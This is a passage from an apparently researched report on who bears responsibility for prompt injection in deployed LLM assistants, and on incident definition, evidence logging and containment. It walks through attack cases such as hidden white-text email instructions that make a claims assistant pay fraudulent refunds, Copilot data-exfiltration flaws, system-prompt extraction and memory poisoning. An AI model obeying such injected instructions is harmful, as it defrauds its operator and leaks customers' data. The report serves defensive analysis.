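Google explicitly links three safeguards to prompt injection: screening the model's input, screening its output, and training and testing the model against hostile text. It labels all three as safeguards that both the model provider and the deployer can implement. The labels only show who can act, so there is a risk that neither company implements the safeguards properly.

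### Duties that fall between the two sides

The insurer may assume that the provider's guardrails catch hidden instructions in incoming emails. The provider also sells the model to companies that never use it to read emails from strangers, and may assume that customers with riskier uses add a stricter filter. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they leave the claims inbox with only the provider's filter, which was designed for customers with less risky uses.

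Testing has a similar gap. The provider can test the model against thousands of attacks but doesn't know that the insurer has attached a refund tool. The insurer can test the whole assistant, but it must repeat the tests for each new model version, and the provider may withdraw the old version before those tests are finished.

Neither the provider nor the deployer is clearly responsible for warning the other about new attacks. A provider hears about them from researchers and its other customers, while the insurer finds out from its refund log. CoSAI encourages organisations to share what they learn from incidents, but its division of duties doesn't require providers and deployers to tell each other about attacks that work.

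Researchers have shown how attackers can exploit an agent that one company designs using another's tools. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), the security company Zenity rebuilt a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's kit for building agents. Zenity emailed the replica a prompt injection, and it replied with customer data. Tenable built a travel-booking agent with the same kit and got it to reveal customers' card details and book a trip for $0.

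Microsoft supplied the kit in both cases, and the builder chose which records the agent could read and what it could do with them. Microsoft might have stopped these attacks with better defences in the kit, and the builder might have stopped them by not giving the agent access to other customers' records.

### Vulnerability or limitation

Who has to deal with a weakness in the product depends largely on whether it is classed as a vulnerability or a limitation, and the provider usually makes that choice. A vulnerability is a defect that the provider undertakes to fix. It normally gets a severity rating and often a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that security teams watch. A limitation is a property of the product that customers have to plan around. They may get no more than a warning in the documentation, and then have to pay for their own safeguards or carry the risk.

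Microsoft (2023) added AI to its published severity scale so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss reports in the same terms. In late 2024, Microsoft rated a prompt injection critical if an attacker could take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user had to click something, the rating dropped to important. Microsoft separately assessed an injection that only altered what the model wrote, which it called a "content-related issue". Getting the model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, was out of scope.

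Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays outsiders between $100 and $30,000 for reporting flaws in the consumer versions of its assistant. It normally pays nothing for injections with no security impact on anyone except the attacker, flaws in applications that users create, or types of flaw that Microsoft is already trying to mitigate broadly. It sends people who find flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. Its highest listed award for manipulating a model's responses, the category that includes prompt injection, is $8,000, compared with $30,000 for code injection. Microsoft ran a separate programme for the business version for a month in early 2026, open only to participants in one hacking event.

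Microsoft may fix a flaw it doesn't pay for, so its bounty list is a poor guide to what it will repair. But the exclusions and the severity scale together show where the company draws its boundary, and two cases from earlier in this report are hard to place on either side of it.

In the phishing email that Barracuda described, hidden text made an assistant add false payment details to a summary. This would apparently count as a content issue on the 2024 scale, because no data leaves the company and the assistant performs no privileged action. But an employee who trusts the summary could send a large payment to a thief.

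The suitcase email, by contrast, makes the assistant pay out the insurer's money without anyone clicking anything. The flaw looks critical because of that effect, but the insurer's own engineers built the assistant, so under rules like Microsoft's the flaw would probably count as the insurer's. If the insurer had bought a finished assistant, the same email could have exposed a vulnerability for the supplier to fix.

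### Four reports that Microsoft closed

In early January 2026, the security engineer John Russell published four findings about Copilot. According to the security company TecnetOne, they covered direct and indirect prompt injections that exposed the system prompt, a way to upload file types that Copilot was supposed to refuse, and commands that ran inside the isolated Linux environment where Copilot executes code. HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026) reports that Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

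According to TecnetOne, Microsoft reasoned that Russell hadn't crossed a security boundary because he had affected only his own session and hadn't gained extra privileges or access to anyone else's data. OWASP's guidance supports Microsoft on the system prompt, treating its exposure as harmful only if the prompt contains secrets or the application relies on it to enforce security.

Russell answered that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs. If so, Copilot's behaviour was not inherent to language models and Microsoft could have done better, although Claude might not refuse reworded versions. But Microsoft's test is whether a weakness harms anyone other than the person exploiting it. Claude's refusals don't settle that, because even a weakness that is easy to prevent may harm nobody else.

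His four findings might still have mattered as steps in a longer attack. Knowing an assistant's instructions can help an attacker write a convincing injection, and a flaw that looks minor alone can do more in combination with others. No published account shows that these four had that effect, but a later Copilot case is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

### Cases that Microsoft repaired

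The best-known repaired vulnerability is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which scored 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale. An outsider could send an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version of Copilot, leak internal data without the recipient clicking anything. Researchers at the security company Aim reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the researchers published their findings in June.

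Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said five months was a long time to fix such a flaw. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since Microsoft first had to bring in the right teams and work out what kind of problem it was. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, but it was not enough because the company then found related weaknesses.

In 2026, Varonis, another security company, reported SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a flaw that could let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine microsoft.com link. The stolen emails could include security codes, according to a Varonis account carried by the Cloud Security Alliance. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in early June, so customers had nothing to install, and Varonis published its findings on June 15, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*.

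CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain* describes three flaws that were each of little concern separately. Microsoft rated the combination critical, which is higher than its 2024 scale would suggest for an attack that needs a click, while the CVSS score was only 6.5, according to The Next Web. A security team that ranks its work by CVSS score would have given the chain a much lower priority than one that uses Microsoft's rating.

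The newest cases are three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) made public on December 3, 2026. The team that had found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, found these too. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, and Microsoft fixed them between September 17 and November 15.

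Even a flaw that the provider agrees to fix can remain open for months. Reprompt, a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot, took from August 2025 to January 2026 to fix. CoSnitch, which Varonis reported in December 2025, took until August 2026, according to the United Nations University. During those months, customers were exposed to flaws they mostly didn't know about and couldn't have fixed themselves. They appear to have been lucky, as HackingPassion reports that no use of Reprompt was detected before the fix, and Cato knows of no customer harmed through ReLeak.

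### What separates the two groups

The simplest principle that fits Microsoft's decisions is that an injection counts as a vulnerability when it lets an attacker harm someone else. This would explain why Microsoft treated EchoLeak, SearchLeak, Reprompt and ReLeak as vulnerabilities but not Russell's four findings. The principle is an old one in computer security, since a user who breaks only their own session usually hasn't gained unauthorised access to anything.

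However, it doesn't tell a deployer what the provider has repaired. Most of the fixes whose details are public closed a route by which data left the product. In 2024 Johann Rehberger, who publishes as Embrace The Red, found that Copilot no longer displayed the links his attack had depended on. His *Microsoft Copilot* adds that prompt injection itself "of course, is still possible". The Reprompt attack got past a guardrail that checked only the first of a series of requests, a mistake that ordinary programming can correct. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) describes such guardrails as Microsoft's recourse against indirect injection.

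The ReLeak flaws had the same structure. Data could leave through web addresses for images, links in documents that Copilot created, or code that it ran. Each route came from a capability Copilot had gained. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made", since the underlying weakness remained. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* likewise argues that every guardrail treats a symptom.

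That criticism is accurate but undersells the repairs. Like the insurer's refund limits, a closed route holds however the attacker words the email.

So in practice, a weakness tends to count as a vulnerability when it harms another person and the provider can close the route. The model's remaining susceptibility counts as a limitation. Copilot had no need to send confidential data to an unknown server, so Microsoft could block the ways it did so. The claims assistant, however, is supposed to send emails and money to people outside the insurer, and nobody can close those routes without switching off the service. Almost all of its risk therefore counts as a limitation, which the insurer has to manage.

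Other organisations use a broader definition. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, lists prompt injection and system prompt leakage as eligible, and rates injection anywhere from low to high. But 0DIN collects reports about other companies' models and doesn't have to repair them, so a broad definition is less of a burden for it than it would be for Microsoft.

### Who is in a position to prevent the loss

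Providers have a good argument for leaving this risk with deployers. The provider didn't decide to let the model pay refunds, and can't see whether a customer's payment software limits them to £200 or £200,000. Two customers can use the same model and face very different potential losses, and each knows its own business far better than the provider does. A provider that had to cover every customer's losses would raise its prices or forbid the riskier uses, and customers who had limited their agents carefully would help pay for those who hadn't.

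Deployers can reply that, however careful they are, they can't retrain the model or inspect how it ranks one passage above another, and they may not know when it has changed. The provider sees attacks on thousands of customers and can improve the defences of all of them at once. If it bears none of the losses, it has less reason to pay for those improvements, although the risk of losing customers still gives it some reason.

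Both arguments are right about the part each side controls. A common rule in law and economics puts a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Under this rule, the refund losses fall mainly on the insurer, which can lower a limit or add a check in an afternoon. Losses caused by a guardrail that inspects only the first request fall on the provider.

As in cloud computing, a supplier should answer for more when it builds more of the system. Microsoft sells Copilot as a finished product and decided that it could display images, write files and run code. All three ReLeak flaws arose from those decisions. Customers could restrict which documents Copilot read, but they hadn't designed the routes by which data could leave. The providers' argument about permissions is therefore strongest when a company sells only access to a model, and much weaker when it attaches the tools itself.

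### Contracts

A contract can divide the losses differently, but standard terms rarely do so in the deployer's favour. Terms for business software, including those of the large AI providers, commonly cap the supplier's liability at about what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. They also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits and include a warning that a model's output may be wrong. Several AI providers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but these promises don't normally cover money that a model sends to a fraudster.

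If the insurer pays £1,500 a month for the model, a cap of twelve months' fees would limit compensation to £18,000, less than the assistant could pay out in two days at its refund limit. The insurer might not get even that, because it would first have to show that the provider had broken a promise. A provider that has called prompt injection a known limitation has probably not promised to prevent it. Insurance may cover part of the remaining loss.

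A small insurer is unlikely to get the liability cap removed. It has a better chance of getting terms that fill gaps between the two sides' responsibilities, such as advance notice of model changes, continued access to the old version for a period, prompt warning of vulnerabilities that affect the insurer, and access to the provider's records after an attack. Each of these helps the insurer with work that only it can do, and costs the provider much less than unlimited liability.

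### Customers and regulators

The contract binds only the two companies. If the assistant sends a customer's address to a stranger, the customer will naturally turn to the insurer, because they have no agreement with the model provider.

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot went against Air Canada. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's rules did not allow this, and it refused to pay. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that idea, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812.

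The tribunal handles small claims, its rulings don't bind other courts, and the case didn't involve an attack on the chatbot. After an attack, an insurer could argue that a criminal caused the harm despite the insurer's reasonable precautions, which is a more serious defence than blaming the software. But the strength of that defence depends on what the insurer knew. The NCSC and others have warned publicly that prompt injection may never go away, and the provider's own documentation may say the same. Clearer warnings from the provider make it harder for a deployer to call an attack unforeseeable.

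UK data protection law divides responsibility in a similar way. The insurer is the "controller" because it decides why and how the assistant uses customers' records, and it has a duty to keep those records secure. The model provider is usually a "processor", a company that handles data on the controller's instructions. Processors have their own security duties, so a leak that began with a provider's careless mistake could lead to claims against both companies.

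Under British financial rules, an insurer that outsources a function remains fully responsible for meeting its regulatory obligations. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act takes the same approach when financial firms use technology suppliers. Since January 2025, the UK and the EU have also had powers to directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical to the financial system. A model provider could one day be designated, but the insurer would keep its own duties, and the regulator will still question the insurer first if the assistant pays fifty false claims and leaves honest customers waiting.

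## What counts as an incident and how to find out what happened

If the claims assistant pays fifty false claims, the regulator will want to know when the attack began, how it worked and whose data it reached. The insurer can answer only if someone noticed the problem, treated it as an incident and could still find a record of what the assistant had read and done. An incident is an event that harms or imminently threatens a system, its data or its users and calls for a response. A response takes people away from other work and may require switching the assistant off, so the insurer needs to decide in advance which events justify one.

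### The conventional model

The usual starting point is NIST SP 800-61, whose third revision is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Later documents disagree about how this revision is organised. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, says it has four stages: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and activities after the incident.

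Those are the phases of the 2012 edition. Revision 3 shows them only as the previous model, with a table that matches them to the new one. The new model follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, identify and protect are continuous preparation, while detect, respond and recover are the response itself. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes the new model correctly in its overview but organises its own procedure by the four old phases. NIST tells organisations to use whichever model suits them.

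According to Nelson and colleagues, incidents used to be relatively rare and usually ended within a day or two, so a separate team could deal with one and review it afterwards. The change came because recovery now often takes weeks or months, and lessons can't wait until it ends. If the insurer discovers on the first morning that the assistant can pay into an account that isn't on file, it should tell the team building its next agent that same day.

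Revision 3 also leaves out detailed technical instructions because these change too quickly for a single document. An organisation that runs an LLM has to write its own, and some habits that work for ordinary software will mislead it.

### What is different about an LLM

Security staff usually look for signs of an intruder, such as a login from an unusual country or known malware. The suitcase email left no such sign, because the assistant used its own account, opened a record it was allowed to open and requested a permitted sum. Kwang-Wook Lee (2026), a lawyer who writes a column on AI and law for the Korean outlet inews24, points out that a valid login doesn't make the work legitimate. A company also has to check whether the account is doing something the company meant to allow.

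Investigators may also fail to reproduce a fault by repeating the input, because a model usually picks each token partly at random. The same email can produce a refund on one attempt and a refusal on the next. If a hidden paragraph in the email triggers a refund 5% of the time, an investigator who replays the email 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no refund, and may wrongly conclude that the email was harmless. It takes 59 replays to bring that chance below 5%.

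An investigation of ordinary software often ends at a defect that a programmer can correct, such as an input field that accepts commands, but a model that follows the white paragraph has no comparable defect.

The AI Safety Institute concludes from difficulties like these that existing frameworks don't adequately cover AI. That is a little unfair to NIST's guide, which doesn't depend on any of the three expectations. In it, Nelson and colleagues warn that some incidents take deep specialist knowledge to find, and they tell investigators to look for "underlying or systemic root causes", in the plural. The insurer can keep the general model, but it still needs a rule for recognising an incident when nothing looks like a break-in, and records that make up for the lack of repeatability.

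### Three ways to define an incident

NIST's guide separates events from incidents. An event is any observable occurrence that involves computing equipment, such as a login or a software update, and an adverse event is one with a negative consequence. The guide takes its definition of an incident from a US law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. Under that definition, an incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises a system or its information by exposing the information, corrupting it or making it unavailable. An occurrence is also an incident if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law or an organisation's security and acceptable-use rules.

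Japan's institute repeats this definition and adds a second term, "AI incident", for an event in which an AI system departs from ethical norms or safety standards in unexpected ways, beyond what society or the organisation will tolerate. The institute notes that people often treat such an event as an ordinary security incident at first and link it to the AI only after analysis.

CoSAI sorts incidents into five groups: data, models, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. The deployment group includes direct and indirect prompt injection, as well as an agent closing the curtains when someone says a harmless "thanks". The framework's summary groups incidents differently and adds problems such as a gradual loss of accuracy. These lists help readers recognise types of attack, but they don't specify how severe an event must be to count as an incident.

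The definitions agree on the basic suitcase case, in which a stranger gets £200. They come apart on less tidy ones.

Suppose first that a filter spots the white paragraph and deletes it before the model sees it. Read literally, the US definition might count this as an incident, because the email was an attempted fraud and so arguably an imminent threat of a violation of law. An insurer that applied the definition this way could have to declare incidents constantly. Under the Japanese definition there was no incident, because the assistant behaved properly. CoSAI describes indirect injection as manipulating outside data "to bypass safeguards", and here the safeguard held. It makes sense to log each blocked attempt as an event and look for patterns. Three hundred attempts in one night would deserve a response. So would a single attempt that copied the exact format of the insurer's real memos,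 because the sender may have inside information.

Suppose the paragraph gets through and the model requests a refund, but the payment software rejects it because it is the fifty-first that day. This still meets the US definition, since the refund would have gone through earlier in the day. The Japanese definition is harder to apply, because an event with no loss may fall below the insurer's tolerance, and an insurer that has read the NCSC's warnings can hardly call a successful injection unexpected. But a definition shouldn't give an organisation fewer incidents just because it understands its risk well. The insurer should declare a low-severity incident, because the same email could work if sent the next morning.

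Harmful output can also occur without an attacker. The assistant might confuse two policy numbers and send one customer's address to another. The US definition covers this because it requires only that the disclosure lacked lawful authority, whether or not anyone intended it. A reply that insults a bereaved customer fits that definition much less well because it exposes and corrupts nothing, though it may break a company rule. The Japanese definition fits this case better, and CoSAI has a category for harmless prompts that lead to abusive or inappropriate output. Both cases need a response, but the insulting reply needs one from customer service more than from the security team.

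The US definition is the best base for the insurer because it doesn't require an incident to be unexpected or to involve an attacker. The insurer can add the Japanese institute's concern with behaviour as another ground for declaring an incident, and use CoSAI's categories to label incidents.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in an attack that had started months earlier. The exchange's own investigation found that a hijacked AI tool had played a part.

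According to the initial report from Binance (2026), an engineer on the wallet team searched the web in June for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered installer. The security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who their colleagues were. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a job-hunting platform and arranged interviews with a fictitious company. After a video call with its supposed chief executive, the second engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

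On October 20, the attackers used the compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They took 233.46 million XRP from five internet-connected wallets in four minutes, then moved on to other currencies. Binance received an internal alert only after large transfers in three currencies, and the last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56 UTC, nearly four hours after the first.

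The theft is an incident under any definition, but it is less clear that it was an AI incident. If the tool did what a logged-in employee appeared to request, it may have worked as designed. Constantin does not establish how the attackers got the tool to help them, so it would be a mistake to cite Binance as a proven case of prompt injection. A security expert says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the exchange's own AI tools became part of the attack, but that would be true whether or not the tools had followed injected instructions.

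What responders call an incident matters less than whether they think to collect the AI tool's records. Binance's first public account, the *Security Incident Update* of October 30, pointed to one engineer's laptop and could easily have led responders away from those records. Four days later, the company described a campaign that combined fake recruitment, malicious downloads, "compromised internal AI tooling" and an advanced method of authorising transfers. This is the sequence the Japanese institute describes, in which analysis reveals that an ordinary security incident involves AI.

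Under the US law's definition, the incident had begun by October 20, when the attackers took over the two developers' systems and so jeopardised them. If the definition required a loss, the incident would have begun nine days later, when the money was being transferred out.

### Who declares it, and how serious it is

Declaring an incident gives people permission to interrupt normal work. In CoSAI's sample chart of roles, the incident commander, who directs the response, is accountable for the declaration, and an AI engineer is responsible for the work behind it. Nelson and colleagues are less specific. They want an organisation to write down its criteria, declare an incident when an adverse event meets them, and consider naming a lead for each incident.

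The head of claims owns the assistant's risk but shouldn't be the only person who can declare an incident. Each declared incident counts against a system that helps the head of claims meet the department's targets, and the head of claims may be unavailable if an attack happens on a Saturday night. It would work better for whoever is on duty in the CISO's team to declare incidents, using criteria the head of claims has approved in advance. The criteria might include any output that follows an instruction from an email, any reply that contains another customer's data, and any refund to an account that isn't on file. The duty team member would tell the head of claims immediately, who could then bring in more people.

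Anyone should be able to report a suspected incident, including customers, whose complaints may be the first sign of trouble. NIST's guide advises organisations to take outsiders' reports seriously. Declaring an incident unnecessarily takes some staff time, but the duty officer can withdraw it an hour later. Waiting until Monday could cost the insurer another day's refunds.

An incident's severity determines how quickly people respond and how many are involved. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive, and suggest weighing factors such as the importance of the system, the effect on operations and data, how far the attack has progressed, who is behind it and whether the organisation can recover. CoSAI adds the likely interest of regulators. Both describe a quick initial estimate of severity followed by a more careful assessment.

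These factors can conflict. Fifty false refunds cost £10,000, and honest claimants have to wait a day. One leaked address costs the insurer nothing directly, but the leak can't be undone, and the harm could be grave if the customer is hiding from a violent former partner. The insurer should probably rate the leak higher, at least until someone has spoken to the customer.

Severity is hard to estimate early in an incident involving an agent because nobody yet knows how many emails contained hidden text. A cautious responder bases the first rating on what the assistant's permissions would have let an attacker do, then lowers it as the records rule out specific actions. Rating the incident by known losses would give a successful injection the lowest priority merely because the insurer hadn't found the other forty-nine emails.

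### Keeping the evidence

NIST defines evidence broadly, as "grounds for belief or disbelief". It expects investigators to record what they do and protect the data they collect, so that others can see where the data came from and that nobody has altered it. Since most incidents never lead to a prosecution, it doesn't expect every organisation to follow courtroom procedures for every incident.

With an LLM, the original output is the evidence most easily lost. CoSAI insists on keeping it in raw form because the model generally won't produce exactly the same text again, even from the same prompt. The provider may also have changed the model since the incident, and the policy record may have a new entry. Asking the assistant why it paid the refund doesn't help much, because it will generate a plausible explanation from whatever is in the new prompt and has no memory of Saturday unless the application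 supplies one.

The table lists what the insurer should record for each email the assistant handles. Most of it comes from CoSAI's longer list.

| Record | What it helps an investigator settle |
|---|---|
| The email as it arrived, with its formatting | Where the text came from and whether the sender hid it from human readers |
| Other retrieved documents, such as the policy record | Whether the instruction came from somewhere other than the email |
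| The full prompt, exactly as the model received it | Whether the hidden text reached the model, and what the insurer's own instructions were |
| The raw output | What the model wrote before any filter changed or blocked it |
| Tool calls, with their details and results | What the assistant tried to do and which attempts succeeded |
| Model version, prompt version and settings | Whether a recent change could explain the behaviour, and which version to test |
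| Identity | Whether the action came through the assistant's own account or an employee's |
| Session number and time | Which email, output and payment belong together, and in what order |

CoSAI also recommends recording response times and token counts. These help to spot unusual activity but are of little use for working out why the assistant paid a particular claim.

The application and the payment software should write these records, and the assistant's account should not be able to edit them, so that an attacker who controls the assistant can't remove the traces. Analysing the log with another LLM is also risky, because the log contains the attacker's paragraph word for word and the second model could follow its instructions too. CoSAI warns that AI-based forensic tools can become targets and suggests running them in isolation. The Japanese institute is more enthusiastic and imagines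 an AI that reads the logs, works out the cause and blocks the attack before any person intervenes. If an insurer built such a tool, it would have a second agent that reads text from strangers and can stop parts of its business.

### Reconstructing the suitcase email

On Monday, a claims supervisor notices that one of Saturday's refunds went to an account that isn't on the customer's file. An investigator uses the session number in the payment record to find everything the assistant handled in that session.

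The full prompt contains the insurer's instructions, including the rule that refunds need evidence of damage, followed by the policy record and the email. A paragraph below the email's signature is written like an internal memo and includes an account number. The raw output contains a request to refund £200 to that account and a reply saying only that the claim is in progress. According to the tool log, the payment software paid the refund and the mail software sent the reply. The paragraph is white text on a white background in the original email, so the sender evidently didn't want a person to read it. A misused employee login is unlikely because the refund request came through the assistant's own account. Neither the model nor the insurer's instructions had changed for weeks.

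The output matches the paragraph in the sum, the account and the content of the reply. This is strong evidence that the paragraph caused the refund, but not proof, because the model might have paid the claim anyway. The investigator can check by disconnecting the payment tool and running the saved prompt through the same model version many times, with and without the paragraph. If the model requests a refund in 30 of 100 runs with the paragraph and in none of the 100 without it, the paragraph almost certainly caused the refund. A search of the other saved prompts for similar wording then finds three more emails, one of which also led to a payment.

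Suppose instead that the insurer discarded the full prompt and the incoming email after the assistant replied. These are the records a company worried about privacy is most likely to discard, because they contain the most personal information. The investigator still has the output, tool calls, versions, identity and session number. These show that the assistant looked up a policy, paid £200 to an unfamiliar account and sent a bland reply.

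At least three explanations fit. The email may have contained a hidden instruction. The claimant may have openly asked for payment to a new account, and the model may have ignored the rule about evidence on its own. Or someone may have planted an instruction in another document that the assistant read. Each would need a different fix. The output might mention that the claims team had approved the case, which would be a clue, but models sometimes invent such details. Without the prompt, the investigator can't replay it or search for its wording, so the second fraudulent payment probably goes unnoticed as well.

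### Logs and privacy

The complete log also contains the names, bank details, home addresses and anything else that claimants put in their emails, including medical details. A thief who gained access to the log could read all of this without tricking the assistant. Data protection law in the UK and the EU requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

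Lee says that records of what an AI read and did help a company find the cause of an incident and show what precautions it had taken. A company should therefore decide at the outset what to keep, for how long and who may look at it. CoSAI likewise advises setting retention goals when designing the system.

Automatically removing personal details before storage can destroy evidence. It would delete the account number in the white paragraph, which links that paragraph to the payment. Replacing each account number with its own code, used wherever that number appears, would preserve the link. Only a few authorised people would hold the key that turns the codes back into numbers.

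It is harder to decide how long to keep records. Thirty days of full text could be too short, even if supervisors read the refund log every weekday. The attack on Binance took nearly five months from the first download to the theft, and a company with a thirty-day limit would have lost the earliest records by then. But keeping every claimant's email for half a year in case of a slow attack is hard to justify for a system that pays small refunds. The insurer could keep full text for perhaps ninety days under tight access controls, then keep only the tool calls, versions and session numbers, and suspend deletion as soon as anyone declares an incident. It would still be unable to fully reconstruct some slow attacks, and the head of claims should know that when choosing the period.

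### Why there is rarely one cause

The model was tricked in the suitcase case, but an investigation that stopped there would miss the other causes. The stranger also needed an application that passed hidden text to the model, a refund tool that paid into any account the model named, and a rule about evidence that existed only in the prompt. Nobody read the log at weekends, which left time for dozens more emails. If the insurer had changed the refund tool or enforced the evidence rule in ordinary code, the stranger would have got nothing even if the model had followed the hidden text.

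An investigator can test each possible cause by asking whether the loss would have happened without it. CoSAI suggests checking for flaws in the design, mistakes in setting up safeguards, failures in daily operation and new attack techniques. An incident may well involve all four. The model's susceptibility to deception also counts as a cause under this test, but the insurer can do least about it.

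The causes may also lie in different companies. In one of the Japanese institute's invented scenarios, a planning agent reads an external report containing a hidden instruction and orders an unauthorised shipment at night. The AI's developer says the model is normal, and its supplier says the command was unexpected. Both statements could be accurate, and the user still wouldn't know what happened. The insurer would be in the same position if its contract gave it no access to the provider's records.

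An organisation can use a long list of contributing factors to avoid holding anyone to account. CoSAI recommends reviews that look for weaknesses in the system and avoid blame. This encourages people to speak openly, and reviewers can still name who could have changed each factor. The engineering lead could have changed what the application passed to the model. The head of claims approved payments at weekends without a check.

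### Whom to tell, and by when

Several laws may oblige an organisation to report an incident, often before it understands the cause. The table gives the main European ones.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in the EU and UK versions | The controller (here, the insurer) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware; affected people without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
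| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms in the EU, including most insurers | A major technology-related incident | 4 hours after classing it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware; an update within a further 72 hours; a final report within a month of the update |
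| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health or property | Normally 15 days, and less for deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure |

The data protection rule is the most likely to apply to a British insurer. It covers accidental disclosures as well as attacks, so a leaked address can require a report even if the assistant merely confused two policies. Fifty fraudulent refunds might not require one if no personal data was compromised. The insurer would probably still have to tell its financial regulators about them, because British rules require firms to disclose anything a regulator would reasonably expect to be told. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the EU's reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, but this would not change the British rule.

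DORA has applied since January 2025 and would matter if the insurer had an EU subsidiary. One test for a major incident is a loss above €100,000, far more than a day of false refunds would cost, but a firm also has to consider the number of customers affected and any malicious access to its systems. NIS2 doesn't list insurance among its sectors. It is a directive, so each member state has to write it into national law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline. An organisation that works in several countries has to check the rules in each.

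The AI Act's reporting duty is the least settled. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them, until December 2027 for the uses the Act lists by purpose. Those uses include pricing life and health insurance but apparently not refunding damaged luggage, so the claims assistant probably wouldn't be covered. If it were, the insurer would have to report incidents as what the Act calls a "provider", because it built the assistant and put it into service under its own name. Separately, since August 2025 the Act has required the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

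Most of these deadlines run from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident or classes it as major, and several allow it to send details later. An early notice should therefore separate what investigators have confirmed from what they suspect. Binance issued its first statement to customers about two and a half hours after the last transfer, saying only that the initial investigation suggested the incident "may involve" an engineer's laptop. That wording was consistent with the company's account four days later, which described the fake interview and the AI tool.

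## Stopping an attack, repairing the system and checking the repair

More emails with hidden paragraphs may arrive while the insurer drafts its first notice to a regulator. Containment means stopping an incident from doing further harm before anyone has removed its cause. In *Incident response for AI* (2026), Microsoft advises responders to stop the harm first and investigate in parallel, but the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) tells them to take forensic copies before containment. These conflict if copying takes an hour and the assistant is still paying out. An insurer that already saves every prompt and output largely avoids this conflict. One that doesn't should normally stop the payments and accept that it may lose some evidence.

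### Containing the claims assistant

Suppose the duty officer learns on a Saturday evening that the assistant has paid six refunds to unfamiliar accounts.

The officer starts by having an engineer withdraw the refund tool. Without permission to call the payment software, the assistant can't make a payment, whatever an email says. Up to 50 honest claimants a day then have to wait for an employee to approve their refunds, but the assistant can still look up policies and answer questions. This step destroys little evidence if the engineer records the old permissions first and doesn't restart the application, because a restart could erase refund requests waiting in its queue. The model also keeps running, so responders can see which new emails would have led to a payment. However, the assistant can still send out other customers' data. If the officer suspects a leak, the engineer has to withdraw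 the email tool at the same time, and customers then get no replies.

The insurer may next have to revoke the application's credentials, the keys and passwords that give it access to the mail, policy and payment systems. It must do so if a key has appeared in an output, or if the attacker may have got into the insurer's computers, as the Binance thieves did. The stranger with the suitcase never obtained any credentials, because the assistant used its own on the stranger's behalf. Revoking the credentials completely stops the assistant and any other program that shares its account. An administrator who deletes the account instead of disabling it may also delete its activity history and the list of open sessions.

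The officer then cuts off the source of the instructions. Blocking one sender takes almost no effort but achieves little, since the attacker can open another email account within minutes. Holding back every outside email works, but it also stops the assistant's work. A compromise is to send anything that resembles the known attack to an employee and let the rest through, but this will miss a reworded version. Whoever clears the inbox has to keep the original messages, because a forwarded copy can lose the headers that show where an email came from and the formatting that shows the text was white.

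The assistant has so far kept nothing between emails. Suppose the insurer had let it write a short note about each customer, so that customers didn't have to repeat themselves. A hidden paragraph in an email could make the assistant add a note saying that a customer's claims are already approved, and the assistant would read that note with the customer's next email. Resetting the memory removes the false note along with all the accurate ones, and may destroy the only record of what the attacker planted. Under CoSAI's playbook for such attacks, responders therefore block access to the suspect entries, take a snapshot and compare the entries with earlier harmless ones before deleting anything.

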